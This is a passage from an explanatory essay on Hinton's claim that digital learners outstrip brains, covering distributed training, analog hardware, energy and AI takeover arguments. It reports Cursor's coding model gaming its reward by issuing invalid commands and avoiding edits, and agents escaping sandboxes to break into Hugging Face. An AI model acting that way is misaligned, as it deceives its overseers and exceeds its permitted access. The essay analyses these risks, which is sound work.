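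The limit on useful batch size also rises with the total amount of training text, but more slowly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate in which the limit grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47. By that estimate, 100 times as much text makes the useful batch about nine times as large, so training takes about 11 times as many steps. Engineers can't avoid the extra steps by adding copies, because each step depends on the weights that the previous one produced.

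Pooling also suits plentiful data better than scarce data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed supply of text and found that the best batch size was smaller than in ordinary training. With a model of 1.5 billion weights and 1 billion tokens of text, a small batch on fewer chips could reach a lower loss than a large batch on more chips within the same time limit. Many copies working in parallel can therefore be a handicap when there is little data and a lot of time to go over it, which are the conditions closest to a child's.

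### Copies that drift apart

In standard training, the copies exchange gradients at every step, which requires very fast connections. Sending a trillion 16-bit numbers once over a link that carries 5 billion bits a second would take about 53 minutes. Training each copy alone and averaging the weights at the end would require much less communication, but by then the weights may differ too much for averaging to work.

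In the two-weight network, where the output is w2·w1·x, the weights 1 and 2 give an output of 2 when the input is 1. The weights −1 and −2 give the same output. If one copy has the first pair and another has the second, both are correct, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

Averaging finished weights can go wrong even with a single weight, because the finished values don't show how strongly each copy's loss depends on it. Suppose one copy's loss is ½(w − 1)² and the other's is 9 times ½(w − 3)², because its data depend more heavily on this weight. If the copies average their gradients at every step, they end at 2.8, which gives the lowest possible mean loss, 0.9. If each trains alone until it finishes, they reach 1 and 3, and the average of 2 gives a mean loss of 2.5.

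*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a workable compromise. All the copies start with the same weights, and each trains alone on its own data for several hundred steps. The system then averages the changes in their weights and uses the result like a gradient to update a shared set of weights. This update has momentum, which means that it continues part of the previous update. Every copy then starts the next round from the shared weights.

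Eight copies of a model with 150 million weights, exchanging what they had learned every 500 steps, reached a slightly lower loss than standard training with the same amount of data and computation. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When each copy received text on different subjects, the final result was about as good as when the researchers distributed the text at random.

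*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) independently repeated the experiment at the same size and also trained a model on machines in three countries. It confirmed the basic result, but found that adding copies did not speed up early training the way standard averaging would. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models of increasing size. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent worse than standard training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent worse for one with 2.4 billion weights. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than standard training at that size, and it also did better in runs with 4 billion and 10 billion weights.

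In April 2026, Google released a version that doesn't need the copies to stay synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the weights into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece at each step, cycling through all of them every 24 steps. Copies that have crashed or fallen behind can miss an exchange and rejoin later.

| Source | Weights | Copies | Steps between exchanges | DiLoCo | Standard training |
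|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | 500 | loss 2.709 | loss 2.728 |
| Charles and colleagues | 35 million | 8 | 30 | loss 3.621 | loss 3.485 |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | loss 2.351 | loss 2.326 |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 2 | 30 | loss 2.323 | loss 2.326 |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 69.8% on text tests | 70.1% on text tests |

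(The losses in the first row are conversions from perplexities of 15.02 and 15.30.)

Google also used the new version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the training needed links of only 2 to 5 billion bits a second and was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same distances. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required connection speed fell from 198 billion bits a second to 0.84 billion.

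Some coordination is still necessary. Google's researchers trained a smaller model on chips of different speeds. When they updated the shared weights as soon as any one copy sent its results, the average score on picture tests was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when they waited for all eight copies. Waiting briefly for copies that were nearly ready raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

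Other groups have relaxed the requirements further. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone could help train over ordinary internet connections. The copies exchanged heavily compressed information infrequently, and the resulting model was broadly competitive with models of similar size that companies had trained in one place. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the copies' weights never match exactly, yet the copies learn about as well as with the original method. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether techniques for combining separately trained models could reduce interference between the copies.

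### More text or more learning from each text

Charles and colleagues used DiLoCo to train a 2.4-billion-weight model with different numbers of copies, keeping the total amount of text the same. The loss was 2.317 with one copy, 2.323 with two, 2.332 with four and 2.351 with eight, so dividing a fixed amount of text among more copies makes learning slightly worse. The one-copy version also did better than standard training, although it had no other copies to learn from, so some of DiLoCo's success comes from the outer update with its momentum rather than from pooling.

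Douillard and colleagues found much the same thing. Their eight copies reached a perplexity of 15.02. A single model that processed the same amount of text in smaller batches, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. When they added copies, each with its own text, the results improved up to 16 copies, which reached 14.91. With 64 copies, and four times as much text as the 16 had processed, perplexity was 14.96.

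Pooling lets a model get through more text in the time available, but the copies don't learn more from each page. This greatly increases how much a chatbot can know, because no company could train one on trillions of tokens with a single chip. It doesn't address Sutskever's complaint that people learn more from less data.

### Whether all the copies know at once

In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton as saying in May 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." OhmyNews quotes a later version, in which he compares the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned.

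This comparison fairly describes what happens to the weights during training, since every copy has the same weights after a standard exchange. But one copy rarely learns anything as definite as a fact in one step. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to a fact to store it efficiently, and in a pool of 10,000 copies, each contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average. A closer comparison would be 10,000 people who each read a different page and then all faintly remember every page.

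As OhmyNews objected, a chatbot's weights mostly stay fixed once it is in public use, so when one user corrects a mistake, the correction doesn't reach the other copies.

The article also objects that copies on different machines don't do exactly the same calculations, because chips round numbers differently and parallel operations may finish in a different order. That's true, but such tiny differences can hardly prevent pooling, since DiLoCo works even though its copies drift apart for hundreds of steps. The article's stronger objection is that a company would have to filter out jokes, errors and malicious input before learning from conversations. It concludes that global learning in real time is close to impossible, even in principle.

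That conclusion looks too strong, because Cursor, the company that Javed named as an exception, was already doing something fairly similar with a coding model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains the model on live sessions in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the company published on 26 March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions and turns users' reactions, such as whether they keep the model's edits, into rewards. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust all the weights, tests the new version for unexpected losses of ability and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

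In a test with users, the retrained Composer 1.5 made edits that were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. These modest gains are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues also say that the feedback is so noisy that the model needs large batches of it to improve. The model therefore learns what shows up across a great many sessions, and a useful trick that one programmer teaches it will probably not reach everyone else the same day.

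Bad lessons spread to every user as well. Cursor at first discarded any session in which Composer gave an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

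Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organizations. If two companies want code written in opposite styles, a shared model has to infer the style from context or use a compromise like w = 2. Separate weights would avoid the conflict, but each version would then miss some of what the other learns from its users.

### Pooling with other learning rules

In his November 2023 abstract, Hinton described averaging weight changes, then added that digital computation can "also" use backpropagation. He was right to list them separately, because pooling doesn't depend on how a copy calculates its changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* points out that the step that combines the copies "requires no actual gradient". It needs only the difference between each copy's old and new weights. Charles and colleagues note that the average of these differences is generally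 not the gradient of any function, though it works well as a substitute for one.

Feedback alignment, predictive coding or Hebb's rule could also supply such differences. If a rule calculates a change for each example and adds the changes up, copies with the same weights can split the examples and get the same total as one machine. However, averaging would not improve the direction of a poor rule's changes. Hebb's rule does not use the target, so averaging the changes from a thousand copies would not take it into account either.

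Some learning rules would need a different way of combining changes. In Wu and Maass's model of the hippocampus, each synapse has only two possible strengths, so averaging two copies could produce a strength that the synapse cannot have. Since each memory changes only a few synapses, the copies could instead share lists of the synapses that had switched. This would work as long as they rarely switched the same synapse in opposite directions.

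Evolution strategies depend on pooling even more than backpropagation does. If the copies generate their random weight changes from shared seeds, each copy only has to send its score, because the others can recreate its change. A pool of 262,144 copies, the largest that Sarkar and colleagues used for pretraining, could then exchange about 4 million bits per step, at 16 bits per score. That is about 4 million times less than a single gradient for a trillion weights. Yet evolution strategies still need far more computation than backpropagation for pretraining, so easy pooling is little evidence that a learning rule is good.

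People couldn't pool their synaptic changes even if the cortex used backpropagation, because their brains would still differ. If neuroscientists discovered the brain's learning rule and engineers ran it on digital computers, thousands of identical copies of a model could probably pool what they learned with it.

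## Digital and analog hardware, energy and the loss of knowledge at death

Copies of a model can share weights because every digital chip computes the same result from the same numbers. Making chips this consistent requires more energy. Hinton's argument came from considering analog hardware, which uses less energy but ties what a model learns to one device.

### Why the same weight behaves differently on two devices

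A digital chip might treat any voltage above 0.5 volts as a 1 and anything lower as a 0. If one component produces 0.9 volts and another 1.1, both count as a 1. But the chip uses energy to keep the two levels apart, and it needs many transistors for a multiplication that an analog circuit can do with a single component. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) puts the energy of an analog matrix multiplication at tens of femtojoules. A digital chip typically uses 1,000 femtojoules just to read one byte from a small block of memory. A working analog system needs energy for more than the multiplication, so the saving is smaller in practice.

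In an analog circuit, small differences between components affect the output. Suppose two devices should output 2 when the input is 1, and an engineer sets the weight on both to 2. The component in device A conducts 10 percent more than it should, and the one in device B conducts 20 percent less. Learning can correct both devices, but they end up with different weights.

| Setting | Output of device A | Output of device B |
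|---|---|---|
| 2, the intended weight | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.82, learned on A | 2 | 1.45 |
| 2.5, learned on B | 2.75 | 2 |

If a ten-layer network had this mismatch in every layer, weights learned on A would produce an output on B about 4 percent of the correct size.

The knowledge in an analog device need not be lost completely when the device fails. An engineer who had measured both components could convert 1.82 into 2.5. That is easy for one weight but very hard for a trillion, especially if the components also distort their inputs in unknown ways. The gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggested in *Hinton* that a rough copy might be enough if the new device then learned the rest, partly by distillation. In the example, device B would start with an output of 1.45 instead of 0 and have less left to learn. *Edge Training and Inference with Analog ReRAM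 Technology for Hand Gesture Recognition* (2025) also describes adding random variation to the weights during training so that the network learns to tolerate it.

A commenter on the same LessWrong post doubted that mortal machines would be worth building unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than digital ones, because copying is so useful. A company that needs 10,000 machines can train one digital model and copy it. If each analog machine had to learn from scratch, its training would have to be 10,000 times cheaper for the company to spend the same total on training.

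### A brain and a language model on the same electricity meter

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Companies seldom publish comparable figures for their largest models, but Meta did for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Its training took 30.84 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts per chip, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, which is about what 4,100 brains use in 30 years. The figure leaves out cooling, the rest of the computers and any failed experiments, and newer models have probably needed more.

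Older models needed less energy. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025) cites an estimate that training one large language model emitted more than 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If generating the electricity emitted 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, training would have used about 1.25 million kilowatt-hours, or as much energy as about 240 brains.

Copying the model changes the comparison, because a second copy needs no training, while a second person needs another 30 years and 5,300 kilowatt-hours. With 4,100 copies, the training energy per copy is the same as for a person. The same total split among 10 million users is about 2.2 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in four and a half days.

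The model also needs energy every time it answers a question, whereas the brain's 20 watts cover both learning and use. A copy running on eight 700-watt chips draws as much power as 280 brains, though it can serve many people at once. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, report that using trained networks accounts for up to 90 percent of the energy use of commercial deep learning. If training were a tenth of Llama's total energy use, each of the 10 million users would account for about 22 kilowatt-hours of that total, enough to run a brain for 45 days.

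Adding the energy used by schooling and by the pupil's body to the human figure would not come close to closing the several-thousand-fold gap. A teacher who spends 1,000 hours a year with a class of 25 for 13 years uses only about 10 kilowatt-hours of brain energy per pupil. The pupil's body matters more, since it uses roughly five times as much energy as the brain alone, and heating the school adds to that.

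Including the energy used by evolution could close the gap, depending on how we divide that energy. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of their brains had run for 30 years, they would have used about 24 million times Llama's training energy in total, without counting any earlier animals. But people alive today share the benefits of evolution, just as users share a model. Divided among 8 billion people, the total is about 66,000 kilowatt-hours each, around 12 times what one brain uses in 30 years.

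It seems fairer to leave evolution out of the energy comparison. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so if evolution's energy counts toward human learning, it should count toward the models' learning too. Without evolution, training one human takes far less energy than training one model, but digital models can spread their training energy over many users.

Neither is much evidence about the learning rule, because the same rule uses different amounts of energy on different hardware. Spyra kept the hardware the same and measured the energy several rules used on ordinary graphics chips. One of them, Mono-Forward, which trains each layer separately, used up to 41 percent less energy than backpropagation and was also more accurate. The networks were small and classified small images, so the result may not hold for language models. Even if it did, it would explain very little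 of a 4,100-fold difference.

### Backpropagation through a metal plate

Most engineers who build analog networks train a digital simulation of the device by backpropagation and then transfer the weights to the hardware, according to Spall, Guo and Lvovsky in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025). The simulation has to be accurate. For example, an engineer who models device B as a perfect multiplier will settle on a weight of 2, but the real device will output 1.6.

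Wright and colleagues avoided this with physics-aware training, which uses the real device for the forward pass and a simulation only for the backward pass. With device B set to 2, the engineer measures an output of 1.6, so the error is −0.4. In the simulation, raising the setting by 1 raises the output by 1, but on the real device the output rises by only 0.8. The calculated gradient is −0.4 instead of −0.32, which is a quarter too large but has the right sign, so the setting keeps rising until the measured output is 2.

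The researchers tried the method on three physical systems: laser pulses passing through a crystal, a metal plate vibrated by a speaker, and a circuit with a transistor.

| Physical system | Task | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses, five layers | Seven spoken vowels | 93% | about 40% when trained only in simulation |
| Metal plate, three layers | Handwritten digits | 87% | 10% with the plate's effect removed |
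| Transistor circuit | Handwritten digits | 93% | |
| Laser pulses with digital layers | Handwritten digits | 97% | about 90% for the digital layers alone |

The vowel result is the most informative because it shows that backpropagation, which tolerates the rounding in digital chips, can also tolerate an imperfect model of an analog device. The simulation of the laser was very accurate, but its small errors built up over five layers and training in simulation failed. Backpropagation worked once the forward pass ran on the real laser, even though the gradients were approximate.

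However, the networks were tiny. The vowel network had about 250 adjustable physical settings, according to an earlier version of the work, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021). The tasks are easy for a digital computer, and the plate did only about as well as the simplest digital classifier. Wright and colleagues say such systems could in principle use orders of magnitude less energy, but only after training, because the backward pass still runs on a digital computer.

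That limits the total saving. Suppose a digital network uses 10 units of energy in training and 90 in use. If an analog device cuts the energy for use by a factor of 1,000, the total falls only from 100 units to about 10, and training accounts for 99 percent of the new total. Spall, Guo and Lvovsky make a similar point about computing time.

### Sending the error back through the device

An analog device can sometimes do the backward pass as well. A grid of resistors conducts in both directions, so an engineer can send the error back through the components that carried the signal forward. If a component multiplies the signal by 1.6 instead of the intended 2, it also multiplies the error by 1.6, so backpropagation uses the right factor without anyone having to measure it. Synapses mostly transmit in one direction, so the brain can't easily do the same.

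The technique appears in a 2024 version of *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues. They add that most such systems still calculate the nonlinear steps digitally. This requires converters between analog and digital signals, which Hinton wanted to avoid because they use some of the energy saved.

Equilibrium propagation, which gets its gradient by letting a system settle, has also run on real hardware. A machine made by the quantum computing company D-Wave used a version of it to recognize handwritten digits as accurately as software. But the experiment needed external memory to store the machine's state between the two phases of learning. Momeni and colleagues project that methods that get gradients from physics could eventually use about 10,000 times less energy than graphics chips.

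The published review, *Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, Nature, 2025), is optimistic about the field's future, but it describes the work so far as small laboratory demonstrations and reports that no method has yet matched backpropagation's performance on large models. The 2024 version lists stability as one of the greatest difficulties, because a device that changes with temperature or mechanical drift will no longer suit the weights it learned, so knowledge can be lost even while the hardware still works.

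### Optical training with a billion weights

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used light to deliver the error signal in direct feedback alignment, a method that sends the error through fixed random connections. A laser beam carried the error through a material that scattered the light, and a camera recorded the resulting pattern. The scattering multiplied the error by random numbers that nobody had to choose or measure. The material's response drifted by about 3 percent over 20 hours, but much larger drift did no noticeable harm in simulations with handwritten digits.

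The researchers trained a language model with 1.07 billion weights, which they believed was a record for unconventional hardware. The model ran on a digital computer, so its weights could be copied as usual. Only about 330 million weights received the optical signal directly, and backpropagation still carried the signal within each block of the network. The model learned from 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and could process only 24 tokens at a time. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary backpropagation, and the result was worse. On a climate prediction task better suited to the optical device, a network with 134 million weights did about as well as one trained by backpropagation.

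Wang and colleagues measured energy with power meters at the socket. The optical unit drew 27.1 watts and the computer 474.2. For a network with 100 layers of 4,200 units, they reported the energy per training example:

| Method | Joules per example |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation on a graphics chip | 26.1 |
| Direct feedback alignment on a graphics chip | 21.6 |
| Direct feedback alignment with the optical unit | 19.6 |

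The optical system saved 25 percent, but more than two-thirds of that came from changing the learning rule rather than from using light. The measurements also covered a fixed number of training steps, so a method that needs more steps to learn as much could lose the advantage. The optical system almost certainly lost it in the language experiment. Its 20-hour run would have used about 2.1 kilowatt-hours even if the computer had idled at 77 watts throughout, while two hours of ordinary training at 474 watts would use less than 1 kilowatt-hour.

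### Learning inside analog memory

Other engineers keep the weights in analog components and change them there with electrical pulses. This is closer to what Hinton had in mind, but the pulses are hard to control. If an upward pulse raises a weight by 0.02 and a downward pulse lowers it by 0.03, then 100 of each will lower the weight by 1 instead of returning it to its starting value. Training can't average this error away because it is always in the same direction.

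A method called Tiki-Taka adds a second array of components to accumulate the gradients and compensate for the uneven pulses. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this removes the bias of plain gradient descent on such devices. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) tested a related method in a simulation based on measurements of real components. A three-layer network classified 96.9 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.3 percent for ordinary digital training. Making the components respond more evenly would have raised the score to 97.6 percent.

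*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* cites earlier findings that a component needs at least 8 bits, or 256 distinct conductance levels, for competitive accuracy. That is about ten times the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues could distinguish, so brains either tolerate coarser steps or combine many synapses to get finer ones.

The experiments suggest that backpropagation doesn't need digital hardware in principle, since several physical systems can provide a usable gradient or work with an approximate one. Hinton's practical point still holds, because nobody has trained a competitive large model without a digital computer doing most of the computation.

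### What preserving weights adds to learning

Suppose one learner gets ten facts from each book and dies after 1,000 books, while another gets five facts from each book and dies after 10,000. If neither forgets anything and no facts repeat, the second ends up with 50,000 facts and the first with 10,000, even though the first is twice as good at learning from a book.

Hinton's point about immortality is therefore a good reason to expect digital systems to accumulate more knowledge, but not to think they have a better learning rule. To accumulate knowledge, a surviving model also needs capacity for new knowledge and a way to add it without damaging the old. Saving a copy of the old weights prevents permanent loss, but it doesn't combine the old knowledge with the new.

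Saved weights can also help learning indirectly, because engineers can try risky changes and undo them if they fail. When Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss began to climb, NVIDIA's engineers went back to an earlier copy of the weights and changed the settings. A person who has picked up a bad habit can't return their brain to an earlier state and try a different teacher.

One reply to Hinton is that people also have a kind of immortality, through writing and culture. A student can learn calculus in a year without inventing it, and language models got most of their knowledge from human writing. But a book preserves only what its author put into words, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, pass between people mainly through demonstration and practice. Copying a model's weights to a new machine also copies any skills in them that nobody has been able to describe, and a trillion weights can be loaded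 in under an hour.

A textbook can teach any person who knows the language, even though brains differ, and it can also teach a network of any design. This is an advantage over weights, which are useful only to a network with a matching architecture. When a company changes a model's design too much, the new model has to learn from text again, perhaps with the old model as its teacher.

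## What each answer implies for AI risk

In the abstract of his MIT talk, Hinton argues from copying and backpropagation to the conclusion that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. He therefore considers how to make sure it never wants to the most urgent question in AI research. The opposite view, that the brain has the better learning algorithm, can lead to a calmer or a more alarming conclusion than Hinton's.

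### Hinton's inference, step by step

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Digital systems acquire more knowledge than people | Copies that pool what they learn, with enough data and chips |
| Engineers can surpass human intelligence without finding out how the brain learns | A learning rule that is good enough |
| This will happen much sooner than Hinton once thought | More computing power or better training methods |
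| Such systems will want more control | Goals that are easier to achieve with more control |
| People won't be able to stop them | A large gap in ability, whatever its cause |

None of these steps requires backpropagation to be better than the brain's rule. A better rule would make the second and third steps more likely, but copying the model can make up for a worse one. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a job. If 10,000 copies each practise for an hour and pool what they learn, they get the equivalent of ten hours of human practice. This assumes that the pooled hours add up fully, which is optimistic. Copying helps with skills that thousands of copies can practise at once, such as writing code, but not with running a country.

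The last two steps have little to do with learning. Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton expects a superintelligent AI to have a strong desire to survive and gain more control. The usual argument for this is that a system can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running and has more resources. Hinton also said he knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants AI to have something like a maternal instinct.

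A baby can direct its mother despite a large gap in intelligence, but only because she cares about it. Politicians and managers also often direct people who are cleverer than they are, but they are a weaker example because the gap is small and the cleverer people still depend on salaries and have to obey the law. The baby example therefore supports Hinton's view that people should worry most about what an AI wants, though a single case can't show how often such control fails.

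### If the brain has the better algorithm

If people learn more from less data because their brains use a better algorithm, someone may discover it. Engineers could then run it on digital hardware and copy it, so it would have the advantages of both brains and computers. In the example above, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would get 10,000 hours' worth of practice (about five years of full-time work) from each pooled hour, instead of ten hours' worth.

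Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, developed this into a "foom and doom" argument in 2025. "Foom" is a very fast jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90 percent, although he expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous.

Byrnes describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The genome is too small to specify a very complicated algorithm, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used this algorithm to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models lack it and compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

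Byrnes's "algorithm" includes the brain's circuits and objectives as well as its rule for changing synapses. Shapira describes the AI that Byrnes fears as a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses actions and another judges how well things are going. Byrnes could therefore be right even if the cortex uses something close to backpropagation.

He makes three assumptions about how quickly the jump would happen:

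- **Computation.** He expects human-level AI to need less than a thousandth of the computation that trained GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need at most 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in 23 days.
- **Research.** He thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work, and no more than two years on the calendar.
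- **Warning.** He expects the new method to look like an obscure academic project until shortly before the jump, because few people will pay attention to it until it does something language models can't.

Byrnes expects so little warning because the new system would have to work its way up from almost nothing, as AlphaZero did in Go, whereas language models quickly acquire abilities by imitating human text. Most of the difficulty would come before the system reached human level. After that, a larger or faster version could keep improving. He guesses the discovery is five to 25 years away, but says nobody knows.

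### Objections to a sudden jump

Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming chip could train such a system. At about 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chip would take more than six years to do 2 × 10²² operations, so this guess requires an even larger saving in computation. A good gaming chip also has only about 32 gigabytes of memory, and the system would need 100,000 if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses took one byte. The true requirement is unknown. It could be much smaller, since many synapses may be redundant and Landauer estimated a lifetime's memory at a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, but his estimate leaves out most skills.

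Byrnes's argument could hold even if a gaming chip isn't enough. One rough estimate puts the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Even at 15 times Byrnes's upper figure, thousands of organizations could afford to experiment at that scale.

The history of language models raises a more serious objection. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper's small-scale experiments explained less than a factor of ten, and it estimated that other known innovations explained less than another ten, leaving a factor of more than 220. It found that much of the gain came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If a brain-like algorithm behaves the same way, a small group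 might not notice how good it is, or might need a large data centre to benefit from it.

Byrnes thinks this history is a poor guide. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), he compares three estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. He argues that such gains depend on features of language models, especially their need for large amounts of data and computation, that a brain-like system wouldn't share. That may be true, but nobody has built such a system, so his low estimates of what it would need are also untested.

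Another objection, associated with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is that early versions of a powerful technology usually work badly but are still useful, so companies adopt them and improve them gradually. Byrnes answers that the later improvements would be gradual only if something slowed them, and he can't think of anything that would. Slow feedback is a plausible candidate. AlphaZero could train on millions of games against itself, each with a definite result, but a system learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months. Simulations would help only if they were accurate.

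The premise is also uncertain. Some of Byrnes's critics think that the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer, and that language models lack the equivalent of other parts of the brain. If so, developers could add the missing parts to existing models, and large companies would probably find them first. Gains could still be abrupt. Within six years, Atari agents came to need about 500 times less practice while still using backpropagation.

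### The reassuring conclusion

LeCun agrees with Byrnes that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but he isn't worried about extinction "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). If machines can't learn about the world as efficiently as a child does, superintelligence requires a discovery nobody has made. In December, *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reported his view that a system can answer fluently and write code without understanding how the physical world works.

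The results of 2026 don't show current methods stalling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that gets steeper, to past results on four measures of capability, then checked which best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 later rose from 0.5 percent to nearly 100 percent within the year, though better memory software accounts for part of the rise.

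LeCun could reply that most of these tests have clear answers, so companies can generate as much practice as they need. A model could keep improving on such tests and still be bad at learning a job from a few confusing examples. Progress is also uneven. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its overall index and reported that the model led in mathematics but not in software engineering. This is evidence against the claim that present methods have already stopped producing gains, but not against Sutskever's forecast that they eventually will.

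Even a real plateau would be reassuring only temporarily. LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop a different kind of AI, and if he succeeds, the limit that keeps machines below human level will disappear. He would then have to base his reassurance on another argument that *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* also attributes to him, that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate.

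Hinton starts from much the same point as LeCun. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* (2026), he told European politicians in Dublin in November that being intelligent and sharing human goals are entirely different things. LeCun infers that a very intelligent machine need not want power, while Hinton infers that it need not care about people. Both can be true, but they disagree about whether a machine with some other goal would seek power as a means to it, a question that facts about synapses will not settle.

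### The quarrels of autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right about the cause, but if the agents were being obedient, then neither inefficient learning nor the lack of a drive to dominate protected Hugging Face.

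Hinton compared the attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he expects a "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems. He told Channel 4 News later in November that AI was approaching the point where it could build its own successors without human help, and that governments should not allow this without strict rules, 24 Chasa reported.

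Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record instead. In September he said "All of his predictions have been wrong" and called Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction "not grounded on science". Huang is right that no measurement produces that number. But Hinton denies that it was a prediction, and he pointed out that people had once dismissed rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction, as Constantin recounts.

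During these weeks, Hinton came to think that AI's dangers might arrive sooner. On 27 October the headline of Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026) put superintelligence ten years away. By mid-November, according to 24 Chasa, Hinton said he had until recently expected the dangers in about a decade but now thought they might come much sooner. He had been persuaded by Christiano, who told an audience in Toronto that the risk of losing control of AI within three years was high. Christiano's forecast extended current trends to billions of AI systems that outperform people at almost everything, but it didn't require those systems to learn more efficiently than people.

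### Where the dispute still matters

When a model already matches experts in a field, its data efficiency has little bearing on the harm it can do there. It may have needed thousands of times as much text as a human hacker to learn hacking, but its developer has already paid for that training, and every copy of the model has the resulting skill.

Inefficient learning limits a system most when practice is rare, slow or easy to notice. Suppose a model needs 1,000 attempts to get past an unfamiliar defence. It could make them in an afternoon in a simulation, but a real bank might lock it out after three. A person who needed only two attempts would be more dangerous to that bank. In-context learning narrows this gap. Astra, for example, solved most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people. It's less clear how well that skill carries over to settings where the rules change and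 people fight back.

The dispute also affects who could build dangerous AI and how much notice everyone else would get.

| What turns out to be true | Who could build superhuman AI | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods keep improving | A few companies with large data centres | Increasingly capable public models |
| Better designs make backpropagation far more data-efficient | Those companies first, then others as the methods spread | Some, with abrupt gains |
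| Byrnes's brain-like algorithm works on a few chips | Tens of thousands of groups | Two years or less, possibly none |

The open letter that Hinton signed in October fits the first two rows. According to Constantin, it calls for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record when containment fails. Inspectors can visit a few large companies, but they would have much more trouble finding a small group with ten chips. Byrnes therefore expects little from regulation and wants researchers to figure out how to make brain-like AI safe before anyone gets it to work.
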